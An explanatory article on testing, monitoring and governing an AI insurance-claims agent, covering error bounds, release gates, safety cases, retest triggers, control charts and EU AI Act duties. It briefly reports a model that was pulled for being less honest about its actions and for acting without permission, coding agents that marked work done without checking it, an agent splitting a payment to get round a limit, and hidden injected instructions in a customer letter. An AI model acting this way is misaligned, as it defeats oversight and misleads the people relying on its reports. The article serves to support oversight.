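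OpenAI's guidelines for training its most advanced models name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management. The same post covers OpenAI's decision in autumn 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

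### What a clean result proves

Suppose the claims agent makes no severe error in 300 independent runs. The 95% upper bound is the error rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent runs with no severe error | 95% upper bound | Errors the bound allows in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
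| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An agent that makes no severe errors in 300 test runs could still make about 100 a month if it handles 10,000 decisions a month. The agent may be far better than that, but 300 runs are too few to show it.

If the 300 runs are 10 runs each of 30 cases, they are weaker evidence than 300 runs of different cases. Suppose the agent reveals a diagnosis whenever a relative made the booking, and never otherwise. Repeating a case in which the customer made the booking will never expose this. If all errors depend on the case in this way, the insurer has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. If errors are equally likely in every case, the bound is still 1%. A test without errors can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, so the cautious choice is 9.5%. Resampling the cases doesn't help, because every resample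 also contains zero errors.

The test claims also have to resemble the real ones. If the insurer tested 300 separate disputed claims, and 5% of its 10,000 monthly claims are disputed, the 1% bound allows up to about 5 severe errors a month among those 500 claims. The test gives little evidence about the other 9,500.

Testing alone can't establish very low error rates at a reasonable cost, so the claims insurer also needs controls that work even when the agent makes a mistake. Sure describes a finance agent that may prepare a $75,000 payment but can't send it until the required approval exists. He points out that a log can prove what happened without proving that the limit held. The insurer can have its payment system reject any payment that would bring the total for a claim above $2,000, so the agent can't get around the limit by splitting a large payment. Engineers can test this control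 thousands of times without running the agent.

### Permissions for three kinds of claim

The table applies made-up gates to three kinds of claim. "Documented" claims are for cancellations that cost up to $2,000 and come with a doctor's letter that settles the matter. "Disputed" claims depend on wording such as "medically inadvisable". In "emergency" claims, a customer in a foreign hospital asks the insurer to authorize an operation or a flight home. Each result is the unfavourable end of its interval.

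| | Limit to act within limits | Limit to prepare for approval | Documented | Disputed | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate disputes tested | – | – | 800 | 80 | 30 |
| Forbidden actions | 1% | 5% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Confident errors | 2% | 10% | 1.3% | 8% | 6% |
| Two runs agree | 95% | 60% | 97% | 64% | 88% |
| Missed escalations | 3% | 15% | 2% | 9% | 14% |
| **Permission** | | | **Act within limits** | **Prepare for approval** | **Advise** |

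The error limits are five times looser when a person approves each action. This assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the agent's bad drafts, so a 10% error rate in the drafts becomes 2% in what customers receive. The insurer can check the assumption by mixing known bad drafts into the reviewers' work. If reviewers have become used to good drafts and catch only half of the bad ones, the limits need to be tighter.

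The agent took no forbidden action in any of the three tests. It fails the approval gate for emergency claims only because 30 disputes are too few. It would pass with 60 disputes and no forbidden action. More testing wouldn't justify letting it refuse treatment by itself, because nobody can undo the harm if a patient needed the operation.

The insurer can use the same figures to choose the spending limit. With 4,000 documented claims a month, the 1.3% bound allows up to 52 confident errors, which would lose $104,000 if each were a wrong payment of the full $2,000. Lowering the limit to $1,000 would halve that loss, but staff would handle more claims. The 0.4% bound on forbidden actions allows up to 16 in 4,000 claims, so the agent's email tool should accept only the claimant's own address.

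### Are minimum thresholds a good idea?

In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent to NIST, Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues argue that agents should meet minimum reliability thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before they move from testing to real work. The thresholds would depend on the use. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when its output is final.

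They point to IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control systems that sets the permitted probability of failure according to its consequences. They expect agents working autonomously in critical infrastructure to need between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, and said in March 2026 that no agent came close. By the formula above, demonstrating 99.999% would take about 300,000 independent runs without a failure.

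The exact threshold is arbitrary, since an agent with a 2.1% error rate is hardly more dangerous than one with 1.9%, but the insurer can work out its general size by dividing the number of errors it would accept by the number of decisions. If it would accept two wrongful disclosures a month in 10,000 decisions, the limit is 0.02%. Demonstrating that rate would take about 15,000 error-free independent runs, so the insurer can tell immediately that it also needs a software control.

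People may also optimize for the thresholds. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a NIST draft on testing that warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, developers could meet the limit on missed escalations by making the agent refer everything, so the insurer also needs a limit on needless referrals. Keeping the test cases private doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers still learn something from every failed attempt.

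The most practically important objection to thresholds is that they ignore how people perform. If handlers make unacceptable decisions on 6% of claims, rejecting an agent because it does so on 3% leaves customers worse off. Judging by the noise audit, human staff might also fail a strict consistency threshold.

Few organizations have such figures, but the insurer can collect its own by giving handlers the same cases as the agent and not telling graders who made each decision. Suppose that on 400 separate disputes, handlers make 24 unacceptable decisions and the agent makes 12. The agent's error rate is 3 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 6 points. That would be a good reason to relax a 2% limit on ordinary errors.

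Making fewer mistakes than the staff wouldn't be a reason to relax the limit on forbidden actions. The agent could make half as many mistakes as the staff but more of the severe ones, or repeat one mistake on thousands of claims. The insurer probably also can't reliably tell how often staff cause rare events such as disclosures, because its records contain only the incidents that someone noticed. Ordinary errors are therefore better judged against human performance, and severe errors against the number the company can accept.

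### Reporting to the person who decides

The executive who grants the permission won't read thousands of runs and will need a report of the results. NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models and agents, covers defining the objective, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST released an initial draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, was still referring its readers to the draft, and NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December.

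The draft recommends reporting statistical uncertainty, considering results for individual test items as well as totals, and qualifying any claims. It also describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues also ask that reports include the variation between runs of each task, the effect of rewording, the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, and that every claim specify whether a person will review the agent's work. Transcripts can reveal failures that are not visible in a score. In customer-service tests, they showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

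For the claims agent, the report should contain:

- the permission requested, the kinds of claim it covers and who will review what
- the exact versions of the model, harness, instructions and tools
- where the cases came from, how many separate disputes they represent and what they leave out
- the limits, the date the insurer set them and every earlier attempt to meet them
- the result for each limit, with its interval, the number of unresolved runs and the grader's error rates
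- the worst runs in full
- any exception, with the name of the person who granted it

The summary should make a claim no broader than the test. "The agent is 99% accurate" gives the executive little basis for a decision. A better version would be: "In 800 past cancellation claims with a clear doctor's letter, this version took no forbidden action, so its true rate of forbidden actions on such claims is probably below 0.4%. We tested only letters written in English."

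### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Test results are only part of it. The insurer's main claim might be that the agent can pay documented cancellations up to $2,000 without causing more harm than the company has agreed to accept. That depends on several narrower claims, each needing its own evidence:

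| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The test resembles real work | Cases drawn from past claims and checked by handlers | Customers' behavior changes, or the agent recognizes the test |
| The agent stays within the error limits | Gate results | The grader misses a kind of error |
| Software stops payments over the limit | Direct attempts to exceed it | The agent splits payments across two claims |
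| Staff can reverse a wrong payment | Timed recalls with the bank | Nobody notices the error on the same day |

Setting out the argument this way shows which evidence is missing. For example, a perfect gate result isn't evidence that staff can recall a payment.

OpenAI is one company building such arguments. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an aspiration, because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and left out deployment.

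According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers. Reviewers judge whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access, alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

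Outside assessors are also examining some of the claims. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It divided the question into four claims: that training didn't reward such behavior, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but criticizes OpenAI for giving them less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

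OpenAI's safety case can't replace the insurer's. OpenAI doesn't know what is in the insurer's manual, which tools the claims agent has or how quickly the bank can recall a payment. The insurer can use a developer's evidence about the model, but it has to supply its own evidence about its agent and claims.

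## Testing again after release

A test result covers one version of the agent, one policy and one mix of claims. The insurer relied on such a result when it let its agent pay documented claims of up to $2,000 by itself, so it needs new evidence to justify that permission when any of the three changes.

The insurer makes some of the changes itself, for example by editing the instructions or adding a tool. Others come from outside, such as when the model's developer retires a version or an airline's collapse brings in many claims of a kind that the test barely covered. The model can also change without notice if the insurer requests it by a general name that the developer later assigns to a newer version. The insurer should request a fixed version where one exists and log which version handled each claim.

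There is no accepted timetable for testing again. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-4) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants asked how often to re-evaluate a system, and researchers in the literature asked what should trigger a re-evaluation, but neither group had a settled answer. The insurer therefore has to write its own triggers, preferably at the same time as its release gates.

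### What should trigger a new test

| Trigger | What to rerun | Who decides | When to reduce permission or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | All release gates, with new private cases and a fresh check of the grader | The executive who granted the permission | Keep the old model until the new one passes. If the old one is gone, people approve every payment |
| Edited instructions | Control cases and the fixed set, or all gates if the edit concerns payments, privacy or referrals | Claims manager | Restore the old instructions if a control case fails |
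| New or changed tool | Cases that use the tool, cases where it fails, and attempts to exceed the payment limit | Head of engineering | Disconnect the tool if the limit doesn't hold |
| New policy wording | The panel's votes on the affected cases, then the cases | Head of claims | People decide those claims until the agent passes |
| Different mix of claims | New cases drawn from recent claims | Head of claims | Send the unfamiliar kind to people |
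| Control chart alarm | The fixed set, after a second person regrades the week's sample | Claims manager | Require approval if the regraded rate is still too high |
| Forbidden action or near-miss | Replays from just before the action, and similar cases | Manager on duty | Require approval at once, before investigating |
| Six months with no other trigger | The fixed set and a batch of new private cases | Claims manager | Require approval if the agent fails a gate |

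Even a small edit needs some testing, because a sentence that asks the agent to be friendlier might also make it refer fewer claims.

Going back to an earlier version works only if the insurer kept its instructions, tools and settings as well as the model's name. The earlier version must also have the current policy. Reducing what the agent is permitted to do requires spare staff. If people had to approve 4,000 documented claims a month at ten minutes each, the work would take about 670 hours, which would occupy four full-time handlers. An insurer that has let those handlers go will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running.

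### Sampling live decisions

Each week, the insurer draws 200 of the agent's decisions at random, and handlers grade them by the same standard as in the test. They also review decisions flagged for reasons such as low confidence, an appeal or an unusual payment. Flagged decisions contain more mistakes, but they don't show how often the agent goes wrong overall. If 10 of the 200 random decisions and 30 of 100 flagged ones are bad, pooling them gives an error rate of 13%, while the random sample alone gives 5%.

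Complaints are a poor substitute for the random sample. A customer may appeal a wrong denial, but hardly anyone complains about a wrong payment.

If a tenth of claims are disputed, a random sample of 200 decisions will include only about 20 disputed claims. The insurer can instead sample 100 documented and 100 disputed claims, then weight each group's result by its share of all claims. If 3 decisions in the first group and 23 in the second are bad, the estimated overall rate of bad decisions is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%.

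Handlers should decide some of the sampled claims, perhaps 40 a week, without seeing what the agent did, because someone who has just read "pay" will more easily find reasons to pay. The agent runs only once on each customer's claim, so live records don't measure its consistency. To measure that, the insurer can copy 20 recent files into a test system that can't send money or email, and run the agent on each file five times.

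As in the test, graders should rely on what the payment system recorded, not on the agent's own report. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) examined 45 real sessions of coding agents. The agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code, 186 of them (57.8%) without any check of the work in between, though the work may still have been correct. Of 3,548 requested file changes, 40 never succeeded, and a log that recorded only the start of each action would have shown them as done.

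When handlers disagree with the agent or with each other, the claim becomes a new test case. The insurer should also keep a separate set of cases that never changes and run it every month with the same grader. Otherwise, adding hard cases would lower the score of an agent that hadn't changed. The fixed set also helps explain a rise in live errors. If the agent's score on the fixed set has dropped too, the agent has probably changed. If the score is steady, the claims or the people grading them have probably changed.

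If several disputes in one month depend on what "medically inadvisable" means, the insurer should rewrite the clause. Customers who bought the old policy keep its wording, so the agent has to check which version applies. The test therefore needs cases under both versions.

### A control chart for the error rate

A control chart plots the weekly error rate against a line that random variation should rarely cross. With a normal rate p and n sampled decisions, the usual line is three standard errors above normal:

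alarm line = p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose 5% of the agent's decisions are normally unacceptable. With 200 decisions a week, the line is:

0.05 + 3√(0.05 × 0.95/200) = 9.6%

Twenty or more bad decisions in a week set off the alarm. If the error rate hasn't changed, this happens about once in seven years. If the rate doubles to 10%, the chance of an alarm each week is slightly more than 50%. The same calculation gives a lower limit of 0.4%, so a week with no bad decisions is also suspicious, and the most likely explanation is careless grading.

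**Rare severe errors.** An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a month and reveals a diagnosis in 0.1% of them will do so about 10 times a month. A weekly sample of 200 decisions has only an 18% chance of including one of these disclosures, and each additional bad decision moves the chart by only half a percentage point. A single confirmed disclosure should therefore be enough to trigger a retest.

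**Slow drift.** If the error rate creeps up to 7% and stays there, the alarm goes off in only about 7% of weeks. The average wait is 14 weeks, during which the agent would make more than 600 extra bad decisions. A cumulative sum chart is quicker because it adds up small excesses:

new total = max(0, old total + bad decisions this week − 12)

Here 12 is halfway between the 10 bad decisions expected at a 5% rate and the 14 expected at 7%. The insurer could set the alarm to go off when the running total passes 12. With 14 bad decisions every week, that happens in the seventh week, although no single week reaches 20. The insurer should also set the normal rate in advance. If it recalculates that rate from recent weeks, the alarm line will rise along with the errors.

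A change in the mix of cases can raise the overall rate when the agent hasn't changed, or keep it level when the agent has become worse, as these invented figures show.

| | Documented claims: share, error rate | Disputed claims: share, error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 90%, 3% | 10%, 23% | 5% |
| More disputes, same agent | 80%, 3% | 20%, 23% | 7% |
| Fewer disputes, worse agent | 95%, 4% | 5%, 24% | 5% |

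Separate charts for the two kinds of claim avoid this problem but are less sensitive. With 100 disputed decisions a week, the alarm line on the chart for disputed decisions would be about 36%.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

The limits for disputed claims assume that reviewers catch 80% of the agent's bad drafts, but after months of good drafts, some reviewers will stop reading the files. This is hard to detect from approval rates. If 95% of drafts are good, a careful reviewer who misses some errors and one who barely looks could both approve 97%.

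To measure the catch rate with planted cases, the insurer copies closed claims, writes drafts that contain a known mistake, and mixes them into the reviewers' queue. Software has to stop the payment or letter if a reviewer approves a planted draft. The insurer also needs drafts that a second handler has confirmed are good, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted mistake. The table shows three invented reviewers.

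| Reviewer | Bad drafts rejected | Good drafts rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 75 points |
| B | 6 of 50 (12%) | 4 of 100 (4%) | 8 points |
| C | 45 of 50 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 points |

The difference averages zero for reviewers who ignore what the drafts contain, such as reviewer B, who approves by habit, and reviewer C, who rejects by habit.

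Even with fifty planted drafts, the 95% interval for reviewer A's catch rate is wide, from 67% to 89%. If 8% of the agent's drafts are wrong and reviewers catch only 67% of those, 2.6% of customers get a bad decision, more than the 2% the insurer had planned for.

Planted drafts should also be rare, since frequent ones would keep reviewers more alert than usual. If 2% of 1,000 drafts a month were planted, the whole team would see only 20, so the insurer may have to combine results across reviewers. It should tell staff that the checks exist.

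To find out how much the agent's answer influences people, the insurer can give the same files to different handlers at random, with or without a draft. Suppose handlers decide 90% of files acceptably by themselves, 97% when they see a good draft and 60% when they see a bad one. If the agent is wrong with probability e, the share of acceptable decisions with a draft is:

0.97(1 − e) + 0.60e

At an 8% error rate, this is 94%, so the drafts help overall. They stop helping when the agent's error rate reaches about 19%. Even when the drafts help, they make handlers worse at catching the agent's mistakes. Asking handlers to record a decision before they open the draft should reduce this effect, though it takes more of their time.

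### Gaps in monitoring practice

An insurer would find no established method to copy for testing an agent again after release. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, runs reliably, serves its users well, resists attack, follows the law and benefits society at large. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards in general, and some didn't know what to do when they found an anomaly.

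Several of the gaps directly affect tests of judgment. Participants wanted baselines, and thresholds for how far a system may depart from them before someone acts. They also struggled to detect drift, partly because the correct answers needed for comparison are often late, expensive or missing. An ambiguous claim may have no single correct answer, so the insurer needs its panel after release as well as before.

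People are another weak point. One source that Rao and colleagues cite warns that human monitors may not keep up with a fast, complex system. Questions about how people interact with AI also made up a larger share of the questions participants raised than of those in the literature. The researchers take this as a possible sign that the subject is underexplored.

Companies share little about what goes wrong because they have few incentives to report incidents. Public databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. The publication describes these problems but doesn't test any solutions, so it supports the case for monitoring but not any particular sample size or alarm threshold.

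### Recording and reporting incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" because an executive order told them to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov. The practices mainly address organizations that train or evaluate agents, but the National Law Review says they can also apply to companies that deploy agents.

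In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For the claims agent:

- Splitting a $2,400 payment in two to get around the limit is a control incident.
- If the payment system rejects the second half, the attempt is probably a near-miss.
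- If hidden text in a customer's letter tells the agent to pay, it isn't a control incident, because the definition treats an attacker's instructions as instructions.
- A wrong denial within the agent's authority is an ordinary error, which belongs on the control chart.

The insurer should record the last two as well, under separate headings.

The recommended practices include keeping time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning. The logs should also include rejected actions, because a near-miss may leave no other trace. For example, the error chart may stay flat even if blocked payments rise from 2 a week to 20. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them.

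Good records matter more for agents than for ordinary software, because rerunning the claim may not reproduce the failure. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But detailed logs can expose sensitive information. Khan and Kumar found text resembling passwords or access keys in the logs of 16 of their 45 sessions, and the insurer's logs would contain diagnoses. The insurer should restrict who can read its logs and set a date for deleting them.

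After an incident, the practices call for notifying everyone affected, including third parties, and meeting any legal duty to report. Organizations can then voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to NIST and the National Security Agency. Those reports should cover what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised.

### What the EU AI Act requires

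The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including some in hiring, education and credit assessment. For insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, but not claims handling. An agent that handles travel cancellations would therefore probably fall outside these rules. An agent that authorizes emergency treatment would need closer legal analysis, because the annex also covers emergency patient triage. Separate transparency rules apply even to agents that are not high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required that people be able to tell when they are interacting with AI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists this duty among those the EU did not delay.

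*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain the main high-risk rules. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by EU product law, such as some medical devices.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight (postponed) | The provider must design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it, and remain aware that they may over-rely on it | How to measure over-reliance, and how much is too much |
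| 15, accuracy (postponed) | The system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life | The error rate, the number of runs, and whether identical files must get the same decision |
| 72, monitoring after release (not postponed) | The provider must collect and analyze data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan | Sample sizes, alarm lines and how often to repeat a test |
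| 73, serious incidents (not postponed) | The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities | Near-misses and ordinary bad decisions |

A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the organization that uses the system. An insurer that builds its own agent is usually both.

The start date for the last two articles is unclear. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting. But the EU has postponed several rules, including those that define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty may have no practical effect before December 2027.

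If a provider puts a high-risk system into service before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Replacing the model or serving a new mix of customers can make an old test result worthless. Replacing the model might well count as a significant design change, but a new mix of customers wouldn't.

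A serious incident, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, is a failure that leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A wrongly denied $1,800 claim would rarely qualify as a serious incident, but revealing a diagnosis might, as a breach of data protection law. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, the incident, and within 15 days. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure.

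None of these four articles requires a company to run the same ambiguous case more than once. An agent that makes bad decisions on a random 5% of claims every month could arguably be "consistent" under Article 15 while treating identical customers differently. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, and could address repeated testing there.

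The Act gives providers a reason to plan their retests early. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a provider describes its expected model updates in that assessment, along with the tests each one must pass, those updates may not count as substantial modifications.
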